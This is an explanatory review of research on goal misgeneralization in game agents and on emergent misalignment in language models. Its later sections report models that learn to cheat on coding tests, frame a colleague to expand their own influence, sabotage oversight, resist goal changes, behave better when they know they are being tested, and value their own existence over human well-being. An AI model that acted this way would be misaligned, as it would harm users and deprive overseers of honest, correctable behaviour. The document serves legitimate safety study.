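TekhneMakre answers that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total population grows. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 0.95 surviving offspring each and everyone else leaves 0.90. The gene becomes more common even though the population shrinks. TekhneMakre adds that the size of the human population is partly a by-product of technology, which helps people achieve almost any aim, and that the population could fall once people have better ways of getting what they want. Cannell replies that this argument assumes the future failure it is supposed to prove.

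Cannell's evidence shows that proxies can serve a criterion well for a long time, even among inventive creatures. It doesn't establish what humans aim for, because a large population could result from wanting children, wanting power or having good medicine. During the dialogue, TekhneMakre stopped calling humans "misaligned with evolution", since evolution has no goals to align with. He still held that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a planner that pursues another.

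### How much one case can support

The human case alone is enough to refute the claim that strong selection for a result always produces minds that seek that result. It cannot show how often selection fails to do this, because humans are the only species known to have invented contraception.

How far human aims have drifted from what selection favoured depends on the measure. People leave far fewer copies of their genes than they could, but most still care for their children, as selection favoured. A forecast for AI therefore depends on which of these measures a developer's criterion resembles, and we cannot learn that from human history.

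Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Applied to evolution, the complaint is justified against confident predictions of disaster, but not against the more modest claim that a training criterion is a poor guide to the goals a system will acquire. How poor a guide it is depends on factors such as how closely a proxy correlates with the intended goal during training. Researchers can vary these factors in a trained program, but could never vary them in human evolution.

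## Experiments with game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues first posted their coin experiment in 2021, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain how a program can learn the wrong goal. The game was CoinRun, which generates a new level each time. The agent starts at the left end, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

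When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end but sometimes hit the coin by accident. To account for this, they worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin less often, which suggests that the coin attracted it a little. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so their agent seems to have collected coins only by accident.

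The original 100,000 training levels varied in almost every respect except where the coin was placed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues put the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

### Why the reward could not decide between two goals

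One reward function could give the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and another could give it the same reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In both cases, the level ends when the agent takes the coin.

| Level | What the agent does | Reward for the coin | Reward for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, coin at the end | Runs to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training, coin at the end | Gets stuck halfway | 0 | 0 |
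| Test, coin halfway | Runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 10 |
| Test, coin halfway | Takes the coin | 10 | 0 |

On the training levels, the two functions always give the same reward. Two agents trained with different functions, but from the same starting network and with the same random choices, would therefore have been identical. This means the reward cannot explain why the agent learned to go right instead of to the coin. The explanation must be in what this kind of network and training procedure learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal does, or when the agent achieves the proxy more often than the goal.

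They also say this failure requires two conditions. The intended goal must have a proxy that later separates from it, and training must be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills. Without that variety, the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail in a new level.

Shah and colleagues show that the problem does not depend on neural networks. They describe a program that books flights for a customer by searching for weights on price, stops and night travel that would explain her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. But in each past choice she took the only non-stop flight, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain that equally well. A program that chooses those weights will favour expensive night flights, and in their example it books the flight she would like least.

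### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. This habit was harder to prevent than the one in CoinRun. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

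In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, since the training reward was consistent with both goals.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying. Keys themselves never earned a reward, but the result fits the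 way reinforcement learning passes value back from a reward to the steps that led to it.

The coin agent's behaviour also fitted the goal "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The training method adjusts two parts of the agent together: the policy, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall whether or not a coin was there, and highest just before the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, so correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the policy.

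### What counts as goal misgeneralization

For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment and its behaviour there looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a set of fixed responses. To make this exact, they compare two probabilities for the path that the agent takes:

- P(path | agent) = the sum, over possible goals R, of P(R) × P(path | R)
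- P(path | device) = the sum, over possible devices d, of P(d) × P(path | d)

A *device* is a table that lists a response to each thing the system might observe. A path counts as goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from an agent than from a device. This test was tried on simulated paths in a grid of 400 squares. A path that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. However, these paths were constructed by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in a complex environment.

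Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little more training or a differently worded prompt would be enough to make it do the task well. If someone moved the coin to a ledge higher than the agent had ever learned to jump, the agent might run to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the agent could not have reached the coin even if that had been its goal.

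Both definitions leave some details unsettled. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it is unclear how much extra training counts as "a little". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define low reward. That omission would matter for an agent that collected the coin in 70% of levels, though it doesn't for one that runs straight past the coin.

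### Following the wrong partner

One of Shah and colleagues' cases involved an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. During training, there was often a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The reward never depended on following the partner, although training also included a separate task of predicting the partner's position.

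Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it round the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far lower than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake, but following the partner had always worked well in training.

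An agent can also create a situation that it rarely encountered in training. In another game, the agent earned reward by eating apples and lost it when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, so they gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced levels without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

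### Editing a network's target

Watching an agent cannot show what inside it produces its behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) therefore examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It chose the cheese about 71% of the time, so "reaching the corner" would be a poor description of its goal.

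Mini and colleagues could predict 82.4% of the agent's choices from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Cheese that looked close on the screen attracted the agent even if walls made the route long.

Halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called *channels*, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

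The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of 32,768 numbers in its network. The agent then often ignored the cheese and went towards the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number. This worked better for places near the agent's usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than editing the number, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

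The 11 channels may only record where the cheese is. Changing that record would redirect any agent that was looking for cheese, so these edits do not show that the channels contain a desire for it. In a related edit, Alex Turner, a member of the team, subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, and the agent ignored the cheese. The edit could have removed the agent's attraction to the cheese or made the cheese invisible to it. Adding a different pattern of activity drew the agent to the top right-hand corner, and the two edits could be combined to a limited extent.

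A later master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, studied an agent that had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. In a maze with no locks, it could have gone directly to the gem, but it collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer of the network made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it still navigated competently. This network used the same channels for all the targets, at different levels of activity.

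Such a large addition pushes the network into states it would not reach in ordinary play, so its effect may not show how the agent normally chooses. A gentler edit, which set the activity for some regions of the maze to zero, made the agent avoid those regions every time.

Neither study shows that these networks plan. A network could record where a target is and move towards it without predicting the results of its moves. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimizers.

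### Training where the agent does worst

If a few informative levels can correct a goal, searching for them deliberately makes sense. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring *regret*, the highest expected score any agent could achieve on a level minus the expected score of the agent being trained.

Suppose that the best possible score on every level is 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. One agent always goes efficiently to the corner. Another always goes to the cheese, but slightly inefficiently, so it loses 0.02 on every level.

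| Agent | Average score | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, slightly clumsily | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training for the highest average score would favor the agent with the wrong goal, while training for the smallest worst-case regret would favor the other agent by a wide margin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that an agent pursuing the proxy can come as close to the best average score as training requires if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. They also proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within some small amount of the minimum will score within that amount of the best possible on any later mixture of the same levels.

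In practice, a second program picks levels on which the agent's regret seems high, and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in three simple maze games. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues' figure of 2% for CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to hold for other games.

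The regret-based methods all worked at 1% in the game with cheese in the corner. The most advanced version also created new levels by slightly changing difficult ones, and it calculated the best possible score on each level exactly. It performed well in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Designers can seldom calculate the best possible score outside simple games, so the more practical versions estimated it from the agent's best result so far on a level. In one version of the keys-and-chests game, this estimate was so poor that the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. When none of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, the method worked only if its edits could create levels that did. It also needs a reward that is correct in those rare levels, but designers are most likely to get the reward wrong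 in unusual situations.

### Predicting a goal from its training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained agents to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one target throughout, and others on two in sequence. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

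The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, though training had never required this. For each agent, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give every object a score. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and the colour black had the weakest. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, however, the agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so colour mattered more than shape. Both groups used similar image-processing networks, which suggests that the outcome depends on the particular objects as well as the type of network.

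An agent trained on one target and then another continued to value features of the first, even if the second did not have them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. Similarly, animals normally learn little about a weak cue that they meet together with a strong one. Robert Rescorla's work on animal learning partly inspired Brown and Young's model of these effects.

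In a simplified version of the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training on a target raises both values equally until they add up to 1.

1. An agent trains on a red cross. Red and cross each rise from 0 to 0.5.
2. It then trains on a red ring. Red is already worth 0.5, so the ring needs only another 0.5, which the agent divides equally. Red rises to 0.75 and ring to 0.25.
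3. Cross has kept its value of 0.5. The red cross is now worth 1.25 and the red ring only 1.

In this example, the agent ends up preferring its old target to the one it has just trained on. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With near-ties again left out, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7% of cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1%, so the order mattered in some cases but added little overall. The full model fitted almost as well when Brown and Young tested it on agents they had not used to build it.

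### Is a wrong goal just a failure to generalise?

Machine learning systems often fail to generalise, and Shah and colleagues class goal misgeneralization as one kind of such failure. They argue that it deserves its own name because the system keeps its skills and can use them to do harm. A sceptic could still say that the coin agent simply failed to generalise and that calling its behaviour a goal adds nothing. But the agent that followed its misleading partner scored worse than random movement, which a merely confused agent would be unlikely to do.

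Describing the failure as a goal also gives testable predictions. If the coin agent's goal was to go right, it would pass through an open wall, but if its goal was to go to the wall, it would stop. Brown and Young's scores predicted choices between pairs of objects that they had not used to calculate the scores. Someone who knew only that an agent had failed to generalise could not have predicted either result.

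The objection is stronger for other kinds of system. Shah and colleagues also discuss a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow around them. It came to label any picture with snow as a wolf. They say one can interpret this as a goal of detecting snow, but "it relied on snow" explains the mistakes just as well. The program doesn't act over time or find its way round obstacles, so there is much less for a goal to explain. Even in a maze, the agent that chose between the cheese and the corner according to distance needs a more complicated description than a single goal. (Whether any of these goals is a purpose of the agent's own is a separate question.)

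### The limits of small worlds

Small games are good for finding causes because a researcher can move a coin, leave everything else alone and train the agent again. They show that a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Brown and Young's results are further limited because they trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one training method.

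The possible proxies are fairly easy to list in a game with a coin and a wall. Shah and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which an assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, always in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, even when she preferred video calls. Its designers could have prevented this by varying the training only if they had thought of a pandemic or some other reason to stay at home. Searching for high-regret levels doesn't solve this problem, because the search covers only situations that the designers' simulator can produce.

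The agents in these games are also too simple to detect that they are in training, so their good behaviour in a test is better evidence of their goals than a more capable system's would be.

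## Experiments on goals that language models pick up in training

The game-playing agents learned everything from reward, whereas a language model learns a great deal from text before it receives any. In the first stage, *pre-training*, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The model can then continue a text in the manner of almost anyone who might have written it. Next, the developer trains it on examples of a helpful assistant's answers, and after that on reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes rewards based on human judgements, on another AI system's judgements and, for mathematics and programming, on a program's check of the result. Researchers call any further training of an existing model *fine-tuning*. They can also steer a model without training it by writing a *system prompt*, which gives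 standing instructions before the conversation begins.

Language models are trained on too much text for anyone to list all the proxies in it. But researchers can fine-tune copies of one model on datasets that differ in only one respect, then ask every copy the same questions.

### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. The sample answers contained code with undisclosed security holes. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a plainly harmful request.

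Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with advice as the training data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and absurdly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

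Training on wrong advice in any of the fields produced misaligned answers, while training on correct advice did not. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. The results were much the same for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

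Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had only copied a malicious tone from the sample answers. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding inaccurate answers, with no samples to copy. It also became misaligned. Because a reward provides very little information about what kind of assistant to be, the researchers suspect that training brought out something the model already contained.

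Training on harmless examples can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes produced none.

The size of the effect varies a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the programming examples were insecure, but with health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

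### Which character the model plays

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including any tendency to write as a character who would give it, and such a character does other bad things too. The problem resembles the coin agent's, because the training examples fit both "give bad advice about cars" and "be the sort of character who gives bad advice".

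They looked for these characters inside GPT-4o:

1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into components that often respond to one recognisable kind of text. It gave them 2.1 million components.
2. They measured each component's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 whose activity had grown.
3. They artificially raised these components in the original model and lowered them in the misaligned ones. They kept the ten with the strongest effect on misaligned answers.
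4. They looked up which texts activated those ten most.

The most influential component responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and lowering it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other components responded to sarcasm. In their written reasoning, the misaligned versions of o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

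Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four models with public weights. Amplifying a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents and found that the texts most closely connected with these components were stories about villains and domination. Researchers who use this method start from a misaligned model, so they may only be describing the damage done by harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers this worry by identifying the relevant pattern of activity before any harmful training.

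Changing these components changes what the model writes, which is good evidence that they influence its answers. It is less certain that fine-tuning just swaps one character for another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes repeating the training while forcing the model to keep portraying other characters as before. If the assistant still turned nasty, the damage would not be needed to explain the change.

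A nasty character is also not yet a learned goal. A model that recommends robbing a bank when asked about money is not trying to bring about bank robberies, and it may never mention banks again. The change was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the general nastiness without undoing the habit that caused it.

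### Learning to cheat

In those experiments the researchers chose the bad behaviour. Reward hacking is closer to what happens in ordinary training, because the model discovers on its own that a shortcut is rewarded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's own programming exercises became misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny write in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that these models reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people. Outsiders cannot check this directly, since the models and much of the training procedure are private.

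In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result. They used two families of models with public weights, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and programming exercises with three loopholes, one of which let a program quit before the tests had run. The models learned about the loopholes either from hints in a prompt that also included an instruction not to cheat, or from earlier training on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts.

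Many of the models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. One test made the model a trading assistant at a firm that would expand its AI trading if one more human manager broke the rules, so the model could get the expansion by framing a colleague. The table lists some of the most misaligned runs with hints, and every run in which a model learned to cheat from the articles.

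| How the model learned of the loopholes | Model | Average over all tests | Betley's questions | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 2.1% | 18% |
| Hints | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 1.2% | 27% |
| Hints | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Articles | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Articles | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 39% |
| Articles | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
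| Articles | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment in the Olmo models came from the trading test. This is more worrying than villainous answers to questions, because framing a colleague to expand one's own influence looks more like pursuing a goal. But two runs of the same training gave 65% and 39%, and the smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when the loopholes were closed.

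Jose and Stastny got a clearer effect by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. By the end of training, the models that had discovered how to cheat did so nearly every time. Their misalignment rose as the cheating began, but it did not rise in runs that never discovered how to cheat. Wang and colleagues got an intermediate result with a model that cheated on real programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

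Cheating spreads more easily in some models than in others. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers had trouble using reinforcement learning to get Qwen 3 models to cheat, and found that GPT-OSS models carried cheating from one programming problem to another much more readily.

Larger models are not consistently safer or more dangerous than smaller ones. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, half of whom rewarded short-sighted advice. A validation-seeking 23-year-old who wanted to smoke to stay thin was told "Go for it!", while a cautious new parent asking about smoking got sensible suggestions. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the users who rewarded short-sighted advice than it treated the others.

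Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a therapist (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as the model's assigned role and whether the prompt stated the user's weakness or left the model to infer it. Good behaviour could also earn a high reward in these exercises, so the reward alone did not determine what the models learned.

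### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misalignment spread much less if the training prompt said cheating was acceptable. Jose and Stastny confirmed this in Llama. One of their prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

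Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect when training models on insecure code, which did less damage if the request gave an educational reason for the flaws. In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

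They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. The usual measure of error in predicting an answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01. The error is then 4.6, which training can reduce by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the error is only 0.05, so there is little pressure to change the model's general habits.

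The instruction's effect depends on its content. In the experiments on insecure code, telling the model either that it was malicious or that its code often had subtle errors prevented most of the broad misalignment. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not help. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the instructions that brought out the bad behaviour most strongly before training generally gave the best protection. However, small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's habit of agreeing with users' wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

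A permissive prompt changes what a model learns from an experience without removing the experience, as did the scapegoat sweets that Broberg and Bernstein gave to children before chemotherapy. If the prompt asks for cheating, an obedient assistant can produce a cheating answer as easily as a dishonest assistant can.

Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model this interpretation in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became even more misaligned than models without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Patients who know that a food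 did not make them ill can still develop an aversion to it, and here too a belief held in the background did not prevent the learning. (The causes may be quite different. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character.)

Inoculation prompting has not always worked. Golechha and colleagues tried several such prompts with Olmo and saw no clear benefit. On two tests, the prompts were associated with the most misalignment. Their models had shown only modest misalignment in the first place, which made an improvement harder to detect.

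Inoculation prompting does not necessarily remove the unwanted behaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training instruction in place and almost never without it. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to do this produce an internal state similar to the one the model had during training, even if they are worded differently from the training prompt. A developer who tests such a model with ordinary prompts might therefore miss what it has learned.

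### Earlier training changes what later training does

The documents about reward hacking did not have the effect Jose and Stastny wanted, but they did change the outcome of the later training. In a second experiment, they trained a model on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made this model reason about ethics in that way, but it did not have the same effect on an ordinary Llama model. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one.

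Brown and Young's maze agents also carried preferences from one stage of training into the next. A language model may be able to do this more actively because it can have information about its own training. Jose and Stastny cite a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in connection with *goal-guarding*, in which a model resists training meant to change its goals. If a model does this, preferences it acquired early could affect whether later corrections work.

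The effects of early training don't always last, however. Jose and Stastny describe work at OpenAI in which Korbak and colleagues trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI. The benefits often disappeared after further training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Ordinary questions may miss what a model has learned, so in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested other ways to find it. They deliberately trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to exploit systematic biases in *reward models*, programs that predict how highly people would rate an answer and supply the reward in training. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so that other researchers could test their methods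 on it.

Planting an objective in a model is useful because the researchers who planted it can check whether investigators identify it correctly. But investigators who know there is something to find will search differently from those checking an ordinary model. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that develops gradually over a long training run.

Researchers call models built to misbehave *model organisms*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Most of the models in this section are of this kind. Betley, Wang and Tan selected the harmful or peculiar examples themselves, and Jose and Stastny broke the tests and described the loopholes in the prompt. MacDiarmid's models are closer to ordinary practice because they trained on real exercises, but they too had help in learning about the loopholes. The experiments show that such training can cause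 broad misalignment, but they don't measure how often a developer would cause it by accident. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, they found broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

Measuring a model's internal activity can reveal misalignment earlier than asking it questions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the component for questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model had given any misaligned answers. It was also more active in the model that cheated on programming tasks but passed the 44 questions. Wang and colleagues warn that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and that an unforeseen kind would be harder to find.

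Tests can also mislead because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned Olmo model it was being evaluated improved its behaviour more than telling it to behave well. Their samples were small, and they are not confident in the result.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model pursues reward itself rather than the task by using invented documents to give models contrasting beliefs. The method depends on those beliefs affecting the model as real ones would. Jose and Stastny's results give reason for caution, because their model seemed to hold the belief they had given it but still learned as if it didn't.

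### Do language models have stable preferences?

Models that nobody built to misbehave might also have preferences of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They then estimated a value for each outcome and checked how well these values predicted the choices.

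In their method, each outcome x has an average value μx and a variance σx², which allows for wavering. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the standard function that gives the area under a bell curve. If x has an average value of 1.0, y has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction comes to 0.6 and the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

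Larger models fitted this scheme better and were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report that some value their own existence more than human well-being.

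The figures are good evidence that the answers follow a consistent ranking, but weaker evidence of goals. A model that has learned from human writing which outcomes people consider better could rank them consistently without doing anything to bring them about. The method also averages over repeated answers and over the order of the two options, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between the outcomes even though it had not compared them.

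Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the variation that such averages hide. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. A model's *incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model is right 20% of the time. Its average score is 0.8 too low, so the squared bias is 0.64. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the total error is the sum of the two, 0.80. The incoherence is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.2, which means that 80% of the model's error is systematic.

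Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected. A model with a stable goal of staying switched on should have responded more consistently.

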